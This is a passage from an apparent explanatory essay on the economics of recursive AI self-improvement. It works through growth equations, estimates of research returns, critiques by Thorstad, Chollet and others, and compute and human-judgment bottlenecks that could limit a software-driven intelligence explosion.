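A is software quality, meaning the AI capability or output that a fixed stock of compute yields, and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour speeds up progress. Doubling the workforce doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1 and raises it by 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. If β is 0, a constant workforce produces the same percentage improvement every month. If β is 1, it produces the same absolute improvement every month, which is a falling percentage.

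Under full automation, AI systems do all the research, so E depends on A. If software improvements reduce the compute needed to run each automated researcher, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Chan and colleagues also consider improvements that make each system more capable without making it cheaper to run. They get the same equation by assuming the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

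Substituting kA for E gives

dA/dt = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Every doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). With r = λ/β, there are three possible outcomes:

- If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and the growth rate rises with A. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite at a finite date.
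- If r equals 1, the growth rate stays the same and A grows exponentially.
- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. A still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The speed explosion, with its halving doubling times, is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

### Acceleration and fading in numbers

For their main calculation, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from historical data on three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31 and the next takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of training.

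The table compares this case with one in which λ equals β and one in which λ is only 0.8. All three start with the same doubling time.

| Doubling of A | λ = 1.40 (r = 1.39) | λ = 1.01 (r = 1) | λ = 0.80 (r = 0.79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.2 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 6.0 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 8.1 months |
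| Tenth | 0.4 months | 4.5 months | 16.7 months |
| First ten together | 17.7 months | 45 months | 94 months |
| Total without end | 19 months | no limit | no limit |

If λ is 1.40, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months. A year's progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks. All further doublings would occur within the next two months.

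Chan and colleagues do not expect this infinity to happen, because some problems have a fixed order of steps and hardware can run only so fast. They say that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, although nobody knows how far away those limits are. If r fell to 1 after five doublings, when software was 32 times as good as at the start, progress would settle at 3.9 times the original pace. Researchers have tested equations like this one mainly against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in the table. The calculation also leaves out possible shortages of data and of compute for experiments.

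The column for λ = 0.8 shows how a superhuman system could improve ever more slowly. Even if the automated researchers are already better than any human at every part of the work, they need almost eight years for the first ten doublings, and by then the growth rate is less than a quarter of what it was. The twentieth doubling alone takes about six years. Starting with a more advanced system wouldn't help, because in this case the growth rate falls as A rises.

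A superhuman workforce could still begin with a very large jump in speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test of AI research ability, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day. At that rate, the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. This assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones.

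Even a much smaller jump can make up for a low r for some time. If automation initially multiplies E by ten and λ is 0.8, the initial pace rises 6.3-fold. The first ten doublings then take 15 months, compared with 17.7 months in the accelerating case without such a jump. But progress slows throughout, and by the tenth doubling it is only about 1.5 times as fast as before automation. Someone who saw software become a thousand times better in 15 months would probably call that an explosion, even though each doubling took longer than the one before.

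The value λ = 1.40 is also surprising. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical analysis from the University of Oxford, describes λ as at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and need to coordinate. At 1.40, doubling the workforce would make progress 2.6 times as fast, so researchers would have to help each other more than they hinder each other. If we lower λ to 1 and keep β at 1.01, r falls just below 1 and the acceleration disappears.

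The ratio r could be right even if the separate values of λ and β are wrong. With λ = 1 and the same r, β is about 0.72, and each doubling takes 82% as long as the last. Progress reaches the tenfold pace after 23 months instead of 17, because r determines whether progress accelerates but how quickly it does so depends on the difference λ − β.

### The time between rounds

In the growth equation, every improvement starts helping with research immediately. Ord argues that this assumption makes a singularity look easier to reach than it is. He uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to complete one cycle of the feedback loop. When the improvement is a better way to train large models, the cycle includes designing the method, training a model with it and putting that model to work. Chan and colleagues note that training runs for the most advanced models can take three months or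 more.

To see the effect of a delay in their main case, suppose the automated researchers work for three months with the software they had at the start, then switch to the improved version all at once. The table gives software quality as a multiple of its starting value, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 throughout.

| Time | Improvements used at once | Improvements used every three months |
|---|---|---|
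| 6 months | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 13 | 5.2 |
| 18 months | 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 months | infinite since month 19 | 109 |
| 30 months | – | 2,000 |
| 36 months | – | 330,000 |

With the delay, growth no longer reaches infinity in a finite time, and after a year and a half the results with and without the delay differ by a factor of about 100. Growth is still faster than exponential, because the gain per round keeps rising, from 40% in the first three months to nineteenfold in the last three months of the third year. The model presumably stops being realistic well before then.

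Ord proves a general result. When improvement comes in separate rounds, there is a singularity only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- The improvements add up to more than any finite amount.

If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, ability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds. The fixed six months in a chip factory ruled out infinity in the speed explosion for the same reason. Rounds that take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on are also too slow, because their total time grows without limit. But if the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds finish within two years, and ability passes every finite level even if each round adds only one unit.

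A shrinking doubling time is therefore weaker evidence for a singularity than it seems. If a machine improves twofold in one round, fourfold in the next and sixteenfold after that, its doubling time falls towards zero even if every round lasts a year, but it never reaches a singularity. Ord concludes that a feedback loop whose generation time can't shrink to zero normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time, although such growth looks like a curiosity in the continuous equations.

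Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had found that such growth is possible even in continuous equations. He first showed how sensitive the date of a singularity is to the exponent p in the equation dx/dt = x^p. If one unit of time is the period in which x would grow to 2.72 times its size at its initial exponential rate, x reaches infinity after one unit when p = 2, ten units when p = 1.1 and a hundred when p = 1.01. The singularity disappears only when p falls to 1.

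Ord then replaced the power with x·(1 + log x), which rises slightly faster than x. The solution is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but x stays finite at every date. He explains that research could behave in roughly this way if there are A AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers benefit a little from each other's discoveries. Total progress is then proportional to A·log A.

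Ord gives an exact test for whether A reaches infinity at a finite date when dA/dt = f(A). If f stays positive, this happens exactly when the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value to infinity is finite, because a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) units of time. The integral covers every later value of A, so nobody can tell from a short period of growth whether a singularity lies ahead. For example, A would never become infinite if its monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, although the first three months, at 10%, 20% and 30%, would look hyperbolic.

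As with chess ratings, the choice of scale matters. Chalmers concedes that even if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will fail on some rescaled version of it. Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove a singularity, because if a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord's example is the average time between a machine's mistakes, which becomes infinite when the machine reaches perfect reliability on a fixed set of tasks.

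Ord finds it quite plausible that an explosion would happen in several phases. Progress starts out exponential, at the speed of human researchers. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a faster rate, then levels off as the technology approaches some limit. In this account, growth accelerates beyond an exponential only during the transition from human to machine speed. He warns that this could still be dangerous, because even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would produce a decade's progress every year.

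### Where the components enter

The growth equation has no terms for processing, compression or integration, so matching them to its terms takes interpretation. Processing fits most naturally into E. More or faster chips let a developer run more researchers, or run them faster, which raises k. Doubling k multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ but leaves λ − β unchanged, so progress that was slowing will still slow, but from a higher starting speed. More efficient software also increases E, and because A measures that efficiency, this completes the feedback loop.

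Compression affects E less directly, through each researcher's ability. A better training method reaches a given loss with less compute, so a developer can train a more capable model with the same compute. The equation assumes that this raises effective research labour in proportion to A, but Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. To allow for this, suppose E is proportional to A^m. The growth rate then varies as A^(mλ−β), and progress accelerates if mλ exceeds β.

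With λ = 0.8 and β = 1.01, that requires m to be above 1.26. If capability gains contribute that much to research ability, the fading case accelerates instead. But m may be small if a model is close to its floor of prediction error and further gains in training efficiency add little to its research ability. Even the accelerating case, with λ = 1.40, fades when m is below 0.72.

Integration affects λ, since λ depends on how well a larger workforce shares its results and avoids duplicating work. In the model of a research community in which everyone knows who is ahead, the speed of progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, so λ is 0.5. The community's progress reached infinity because every step forward was assumed to enlarge the community by 1%, however far it had already come, which means that β was 0 in the growth equation. With β at 1.01, the same community's progress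 slows down.

Machines that share results better than people do could have a higher λ. In this equation, raising λ from 0.8 to 1.1 while β stays at 1.01 makes progress accelerate instead of fade, which no number of extra chips can do. Making researchers faster may have a similar advantage over adding more of them, because a single researcher working ten times as fast has nobody to coordinate with.

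β reflects how quickly the remaining improvements to AI become harder to find. This depends on the research problem rather than on who is working on it, so none of the three components determines β. Economists try to infer β and λ together by comparing a field's past research effort with how fast it advanced.

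## Diminishing returns to research

From 1971 to 2014, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Keeping up that pace took more and more people and money. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the same data, r for chips is about 5, well above the threshold of 1 at which progress accelerates, so the growing need for researchers doesn't imply that self-improvement would soon fizzle out.

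### Research effort and what it yields

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its number of researchers. If a thousand researchers once raised crop yields by 2% a year and the same growth now takes two thousand, research productivity has halved. To count researchers, they divide spending on research and development by the average income of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired at that income, so less able researchers on lower pay count for less.

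In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research effort on chips by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of it concerned semiconductors. Effort grew by 6.8% a year while transistor density grew by a steady 35% a year, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year and halved about every ten years. The 18-fold rise in effort depends on what counts as relevant research, but even the narrowest industry-wide count gives an eightfold rise, and the broadest gives a 26-fold one.

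They found the same trend in most other places they looked. The table gives their estimates of β, which reflects how much harder improvements become as a field advances. They assume λ is 1, so r is 1/β. For crops, they did the calculation in two ways.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| US economy as a whole | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
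| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| US companies, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US companies, by market value | three decades | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Cotton was a partial exception, because its research productivity rose slightly in one of the two calculations. In medicine, output per clinical trial fell by about 6% a year for cancer and 7% for heart disease. The blog Nintil mentions a later study by Böeing and Hünermund that extended the method beyond the United States.

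### Why harder research can still accelerate

Bloom and colleagues point out that a more accurate title for "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They find that a constant number of researchers can't sustain a constant percentage improvement. In the growth equation, this means that β is above zero. Progress slows under full automation only if β is also larger than λ, which is a much stronger claim.

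When a field grows at a steady rate, r is that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, r is 35% divided by 6.8%, or about 5. Over the 43 years, density doubled 21.5 times, while effort doubled 4.2 times. We don't need to know λ to calculate r, because a lower λ would lower the estimate of β in the same proportion.

Suppose that every doubling of chip density also doubled the research effort. With a β of 0.2, the next doubling would need only 15% more effort to take as long as the last one, so twice the effort would make progress 1.7 times as fast. With the economy's β of 3.4, keeping up the pace after productivity doubles takes more than ten times the effort. If the effort only doubled, progress would slow to a fifth of its previous speed, because the difficulty would have grown more than the effort.

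The outcome of the speed explosion depends on k, the factor by which the work needed for a doubling rises each time, and the chip figures can be used to estimate it. An 18-fold rise over 21.5 doublings makes k about 1.14, well below the critical value of 2. Yudkowsky's infinite series of doublings would then take 4.7 years instead of 4. This estimate treats transistor density as if it were speed and still ignores the time needed to build factories.

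Moore's law stayed exponential because growing budgets paid for more researchers. Denser chips helped designers but didn't increase their number in proportion.

The chip figure also does not apply directly to automated research because it describes what happened when people and capital grew together. Research spending pays for equipment and materials as well as salaries. Chan and colleagues note that r is lower if only labour grows, which is the relevant case when software has to improve on a fixed stock of compute. If labour and capital contribute in fixed proportions and labour accounts for half of the effect, r for chips falls from 5 to 2.5. It falls below 1 if labour accounts for less than a fifth.

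### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad appeals to diminishing returns to dispute the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that such growth would be extraordinary and that defenders of the claim, including Chalmers and Bostrom, haven't supplied strong enough evidence for it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) counts Thorstad among those who find the premises about accelerating growth undersupported.

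Thorstad also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up an entire process, and physical resources are limited. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance.

His argument that ideas are getting harder to find shows that β is above zero, but not that r is below 1. The economy-wide figures support him, although the chip figures count against him. His point about linear performance depends on the scale used, as it did with chess ratings. Estimating r would require measuring how much each gain in performance adds to research.

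Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. An explosion of many doublings requires r to stay above 1, so a value above 1 today isn't enough. Returns can change within a field. In two categories of cancer research, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it declined. Someone who measured it in 1985 might have wrongly expected it to keep rising.

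But even a value below 1 wouldn't rule out the rapid arrival of a very high level, which Thorstad argues against. A large enough jump in research effort at the start of automation could cause this even while progress slowed.

Luuk adds a model in which ability itself has diminishing returns. A researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability s, and otherwise picks one at random. If a tenth of the hypotheses would work, a researcher with s at 0.1 succeeds in 19% of tests, one with s at 0.9 succeeds in 91%, and a perfect one always succeeds. Raising s from 0.1 to 0.9 makes progress almost five times as fast, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 10%. In Luuk's simulations, this last step made progress between 2% and 12% faster. Better judgment would soon stop helping if researchers only chose from a fixed list, but the most able researchers also add ideas that nobody else had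 thought of, which the model leaves out.

### Chollet's argument from science

AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that science is already a self-improving system because it produces instruments, computers and methods that make later scientists more productive. The number of scientists and their resources have grown exponentially, yet Chollet thinks progress has been roughly linear. Physics, for example, arguably advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it did between 1900 and 1950.

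If software quality grew linearly while research effort grew exponentially, r would fall towards zero. But whether growth is linear depends on what we measure. Moore's law fits Chollet's description of linear progress from exponentially growing effort if we count doublings, because chipmakers achieved one every two years. If we count transistors per chip instead, the number grew about three-million-fold, and r is 5. Physics has no agreed unit of progress, so the comparison between half-centuries can't give us r. Bloom and colleagues avoid the problem by defining an idea as a proportional improvement, such as 1% more output.

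Chollet's other premise, that science already improves itself, is harder to answer. Better tools have helped scientists for centuries without causing an explosion, which is good evidence that feedback through tools alone is too weak to cause one. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because the number of scientists has never grown in proportion to their discoveries. People had to raise, educate and pay them, so research effort (E) depended mostly on population and budgets, whereas automated researchers would multiply as software improved.

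### Estimates for AI software

Estimates of r from chips and crops can only suggest its value for AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured progress by training efficiency, so if a 2025 model matches a 2024 model with a third of the training compute, software quality has tripled. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, although Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of distinct authors.

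The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Language models also have the only 90% interval entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. These intervals are very wide for a quantity that determines whether progress accelerates or fades. If λ is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, ten doublings take between 15 and 28 months at the central estimates, about a year at the top of the highest interval, and more than 14,000 years at the bottom of the lowest.

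Part of the uncertainty comes from the data. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software quality in each field, so they had to assume steady progress. This makes it hard to estimate λ and β separately. They acknowledge that earlier estimates of λ above 1 are unrealistic, but hope that the ratio between λ and β is still informative.

They also describe a calculation based on OpenAI's research inputs since late 2022. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute accounts for two thirds of research input, total input grew roughly 3.2-fold a year. Software quality grew about threefold a year, which puts r at 0.96, just below 1, so the acceleration disappears under a different but reasonable measure of effort.

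### Which way the estimates may be wrong

The most serious problem is that compute grew rapidly while software improved, and some of the improvement may depend on that growth. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but relatively small gains when they train with little. A researcher with a small, fixed amount of compute might never have seen its full benefit. Chan and colleagues therefore expect this problem to make estimates of r too high.

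Ho and Whitfill show that if compute and labour contribute in fixed proportions, with compute accounting for two thirds, then r for labour alone is only a third of their original estimates. This puts all the central values below 1, although the top of the language-model interval stays slightly above it. The size of this correction depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get opposite answers from two versions of their model.

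Training efficiency is also an imperfect measure of what research produces, because only lower running costs directly allow more automated researchers. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Better hardware explains part of this fall, but the returns to research that lowers running costs may still differ greatly from the published estimates of returns to research.

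Counting papers creates a different problem, because fields borrow from each other. Transformers contain residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer. This idea owes a lot to computer vision research, which a count of language papers misses. The omission affects r only if the omitted effort grew at a different rate. Ho and Whitfill think this probably happened in the calculation based on OpenAI, because universities have added researchers and compute more slowly than the leading companies. Including universities would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r.

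Most estimates also leave out what developers do after the main training run, such as further training on reasoning problems and software that lets a model use tools. These methods have greatly improved what models can do, so omitting them probably makes the estimates of r too low.

We can't work out the net effect of these errors, because nobody has measured most of them. The evidence makes a value above 1 plausible, especially for language models when compute is also growing. But it doesn't establish that the value stays above 1 when research has a fixed stock of compute, as a software-only explosion requires.

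### Shrinking gains on a test

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the record already refutes self-amplification. Among other evidence, he cites yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, which fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Yearly spending on AI research and development, meanwhile, rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. He reasons that if models were increasingly automating their own improvement, each improvement should take less effort, but developers are spending more.

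MMLU has a maximum score of 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach it. The table shows two hypothetical series of models that start at 50%. In one, the odds of a correct answer triple every year. In the other, progress accelerates, and the odds triple in the first year, quadruple in the second, and rise fivefold in the third and sixfold in the fourth.

| Year | Steady progress | Gain in points | Accelerating progress | Gain in points |
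|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | – | 50% | – |
| 1 | 75% | 25 | 75% | 25 |
| 2 | 90% | 15 | 92.3% | 17.3 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 98.4% | 6.1 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 99.7% | 1.4 |

By the third year, the accelerating series has the smaller gains because it has less room left to improve. Similarly, a gain of 3.6 points from a score of 90% could be a larger improvement than a gain of 16.1 points from 50%, because it removes 36% of a model's errors rather than 32%.

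Rising spending doesn't show that r is below 1 either. For chips, r was about 5 even though research effort rose 18-fold. El Louadi's figures show spending rising 4.8-fold in five years. If software quality tripled every year over the same period, it improved 243-fold, which would make r about 3.5. This estimate is unreliable because the spending totals come from several different sources and the last is a projection, but it shows that the totals are compatible with high returns.

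A test like MMLU can still show diminishing returns if scores level off far below the maximum while effort keeps growing. Researchers could also fix a score, such as 80%, and measure how much compute developers need to reach it each year. That amount can keep falling after the best models have reached the maximum score.

El Louadi has a stronger argument from the history of AI research. He reports that, up to November 2025, human teams had devised every major new architecture, and that performance had followed smooth scaling laws with no sign of a takeoff. This is reasonable evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun. But r determines what happens once AI systems do the research, and a period when people did most of it can't show whether progress would then accelerate.

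### An experiment to measure r

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of historical data will add little, and propose experiments instead. One would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare the improvements they find. Others would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and measure how much software progress comes from better data.

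To measure r itself, an experimenter would also have to vary the number of researchers and the quality of the software they start with. Suppose groups of 10 and 40 researchers get the same software and the same total compute. If the larger group improves the software twice as fast, λ is 0.5. Another group of 10 then starts with software four times as good. If its percentage improvement per month is half that of the first group of 10, β is 0.5 and r is 1.

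The groups would have to work near the frontier. If they started with software from 2020, they would already know many of the improvements that others found later. Progress on the old software would look too easy, so the estimate of β would be too high and the estimate of r too low.

The experiment would also measure the effect of adding researchers suddenly, whereas historical data come from a workforce that grew over years. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplicated work after a sudden expansion than after a gradual one, so the experiment would probably give a lower λ than the historical record. That λ could also be more relevant, because full automation would be closer to a sudden expansion.

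Automated researchers would make some of this easier, because a company can give every group identical copies of the same model. It could also replace them with the same number of copies of a newer model to measure how much greater ability adds to research, which can't be measured by counting papers. But checking whether the improvements work at the largest scale would take about as much compute as training a leading model, and few organizations have that much. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, because outsiders can't estimate r properly without those figures.

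## Compute, experiments and hard-to-automate work as bottlenecks

A company that ran 20 million automated researchers would still have to test their ideas on its own chips. If the chips could run only a thousand experiments a week, most of the researchers would be waiting for results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, counts this among the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone. The strength of the objection depends on how far extra thinking can substitute for experiments.

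### Bakers and ovens

Suppose a bakery with ten bakers and one oven hires ninety more bakers. The newcomers can shape loaves faster and pack the oven more tightly, but they soon run out of ways to help. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of ovens, and bakeries respond by using 2% more oven space per baker, σ is 2. If they use 0.5% more, σ is 0.5. Economists call two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

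For AI research, the inputs are compute for experiments, K, and labour, L. A standard formula that gives them equal weight is

research effort = (½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 this becomes √(KL), and at σ = 0 it becomes the smaller of K and L. The table starts with both inputs at 1 and increases only labour.

| Labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
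| 100 times | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | no limit | no limit |

If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute puts a ceiling on research effort, but that ceiling can be high. It is 16 times the starting effort at σ = 0.8 and 512 times at σ = 0.9. A value just below 1 would therefore rule out a singularity in the strict sense but still allow a very large increase in the pace of research.

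### What AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu put a formula of this kind into the growth equation for software. Its parameters are λ, the effect of extra research effort, and β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find. With a fixed stock of compute and full automation, the condition for accelerating progress depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, as it would if compute didn't matter.
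- If σ equals 1, λ first has to be multiplied by labour's share of research effort, and the result must exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so improvements would have to get easier as software got better.

In the last case, a constant human workforce could produce an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. The data consist of 27 observations, each giving one company's staff, wages, compute and chip rental price for one year. If companies keep their costs down, σ should determine how much their compute per employee responds to relative prices.

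In the first version of the model, researchers need compute of any kind, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. In the second, they need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, and the estimate is −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

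Both results come from the same trend, a shift in spending from wages to compute. Suppose the price of a computing operation halves while the largest training run grows eightfold. A full-size test then costs four times as much. When companies spend a larger share of their money on something that has become cheaper, they are substituting it for labour. They probably can't do without it if that share grows even though it has become more expensive.

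Whitfill and Wu don't choose firmly between the versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate so much. A serious weakness of the second is that it assumes, based on one press report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This holds the number of full-size experiments constant, so the data contain no real changes in the quantity the second version is about. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that its estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

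Their data also can't show what very different researchers would do. The model treats all staff as alike, and no company has ever hired people who think ten times as fast. Such researchers might choose much better experiments, or they might only start waiting for chips sooner.

### Making experiments go further

More efficient software can make compute go further, both for experiments and for running AI researchers. If both inputs double whenever software quality doubles, research effort doubles too, whatever σ is, and the condition is again that λ exceeds β. This holds in the first version of Whitfill and Wu's model but not in the second, where better software also improves the largest AI model and convincing experiments have to scale with it.

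Researchers could escape the second version by learning more from small tests. If they can predict the results of the largest run from an experiment a thousandth its size, the same compute covers a thousand experiments. A fixed factor of a thousand doesn't change the condition for an explosion, but a factor that kept growing as automated researchers got better at extrapolating would. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, though small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. They consider the question open until companies release more data, which seems right.

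### Cheaper work and more kinds of work

Some research tasks may also resist automation. Karthik Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on tasks that AI can already perform, so it rises if automated coding needs half as much compute. Capability, written α, is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. It would rise if, for example, AI became able to choose research projects, a task only people could do before.

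Even with unlimited compute for running AI systems, research capacity can't exceed

L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers and σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another. At σ = 0.5, the exponent is 2. Research then behaves like a project whose stages follow one another, so that its total time is the sum of the times for each stage. If machines complete half of the work instantly, half remains. The people who used to do the automated half can help with the rest, which halves the time once more, so the project takes a quarter as long.

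A second limit is the total supply of labour, human and automated. The table shows research capacity at σ = 0.5 as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone. Each column assumes a different amount of AI labour, in multiples of the human workforce.

| Share of tasks automated | 9 times | 99 times | 999 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.96 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 55 | 92 | 100 |
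| 99% | 10 | 100 | 925 | 10,000 |

Both sides of the debate can use these figures. A sceptic can say that even automating half of all research makes it at most four times as productive, however many copies a company runs. An advocate can reply that a company doesn't have to automate everything, because automating 99% allows up to a 10,000-fold increase. The ceiling depends heavily on the last few percent and on σ. At σ = 0, the ceilings for automating 50%, 90% and 99% of research fall to 2, 10 and 100 times.

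For progress to keep accelerating, efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough, which for Tadepalli means that each has a return above 1. The return on efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. He estimates it at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The return on capability is the same measure for the ceiling set by human work, and he estimates it at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

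Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the growth of AI capability from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that a model completes half of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

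This step is the least convincing part of the calculation. Applied to the whole trend, including growth in compute, it implies that the remaining human work shrinks by about 92% a year, yet the leading companies still employ thousands of researchers. METR's 96 timed tasks may not represent all research work, and an AI that completes a task half of the time doesn't necessarily replace the people who do that work.

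Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as a probability, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Estimates of its growth range from 1.09-fold to about 3.2-fold a year. The lowest comes from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that most of the gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023 depended on training at a larger scale. If efficiency grew 1.09-fold a year, its return would be about 0.1, which would rule out a software-only explosion.

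The model doesn't include compute for experiments, so even a favourable result wouldn't answer Whitfill and Wu. It also can't describe full automation, because people always do some of the tasks in it.

### Work that waits for human judgment

Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that some work may stay with people because a project consists of many small decisions, and an AI agent can't predict what its user wants in the novel ones. Someone has to specify those, check the results and correct mistakes, so a project twice as large needs twice as much human effort. The argument has the same structure as Amdahl's law, with human judgment as the serial part.

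In Liang's simulations in which 30% of decisions were novel, an ordinary agent needed 0.84 units of human effort per decision and a much more capable one needed 0.36. In a separate calculation, an agent that could infer 99% of what people wanted needed 0.06 units, compared with 1.05 for one that could infer nothing. Human effort still grew in proportion to the size of the project in every case.

That proportionality follows from the assumptions, as Liang acknowledges. It could fail if agents learned during a project, making novel decisions rarer over time, or if they pursued goals without asking anyone. The first possibility may be especially likely in AI research, because a program can often check whether a change made a model better, although choices about which problems to work on are harder to check. Even within Liang's assumptions, reducing human effort from 1.05 to 0.06 units lets the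 same people direct about 17 times as much work.

### Feedback through hardware

A shortage of compute matters less if AI systems also help to produce more of it. Better software can speed up chip design, better chips allow more experiments, and the revenue from both pays for further research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these connections across several fields of research. In their model, growth accelerates if the combined technological and economic feedback outweighs diminishing returns.

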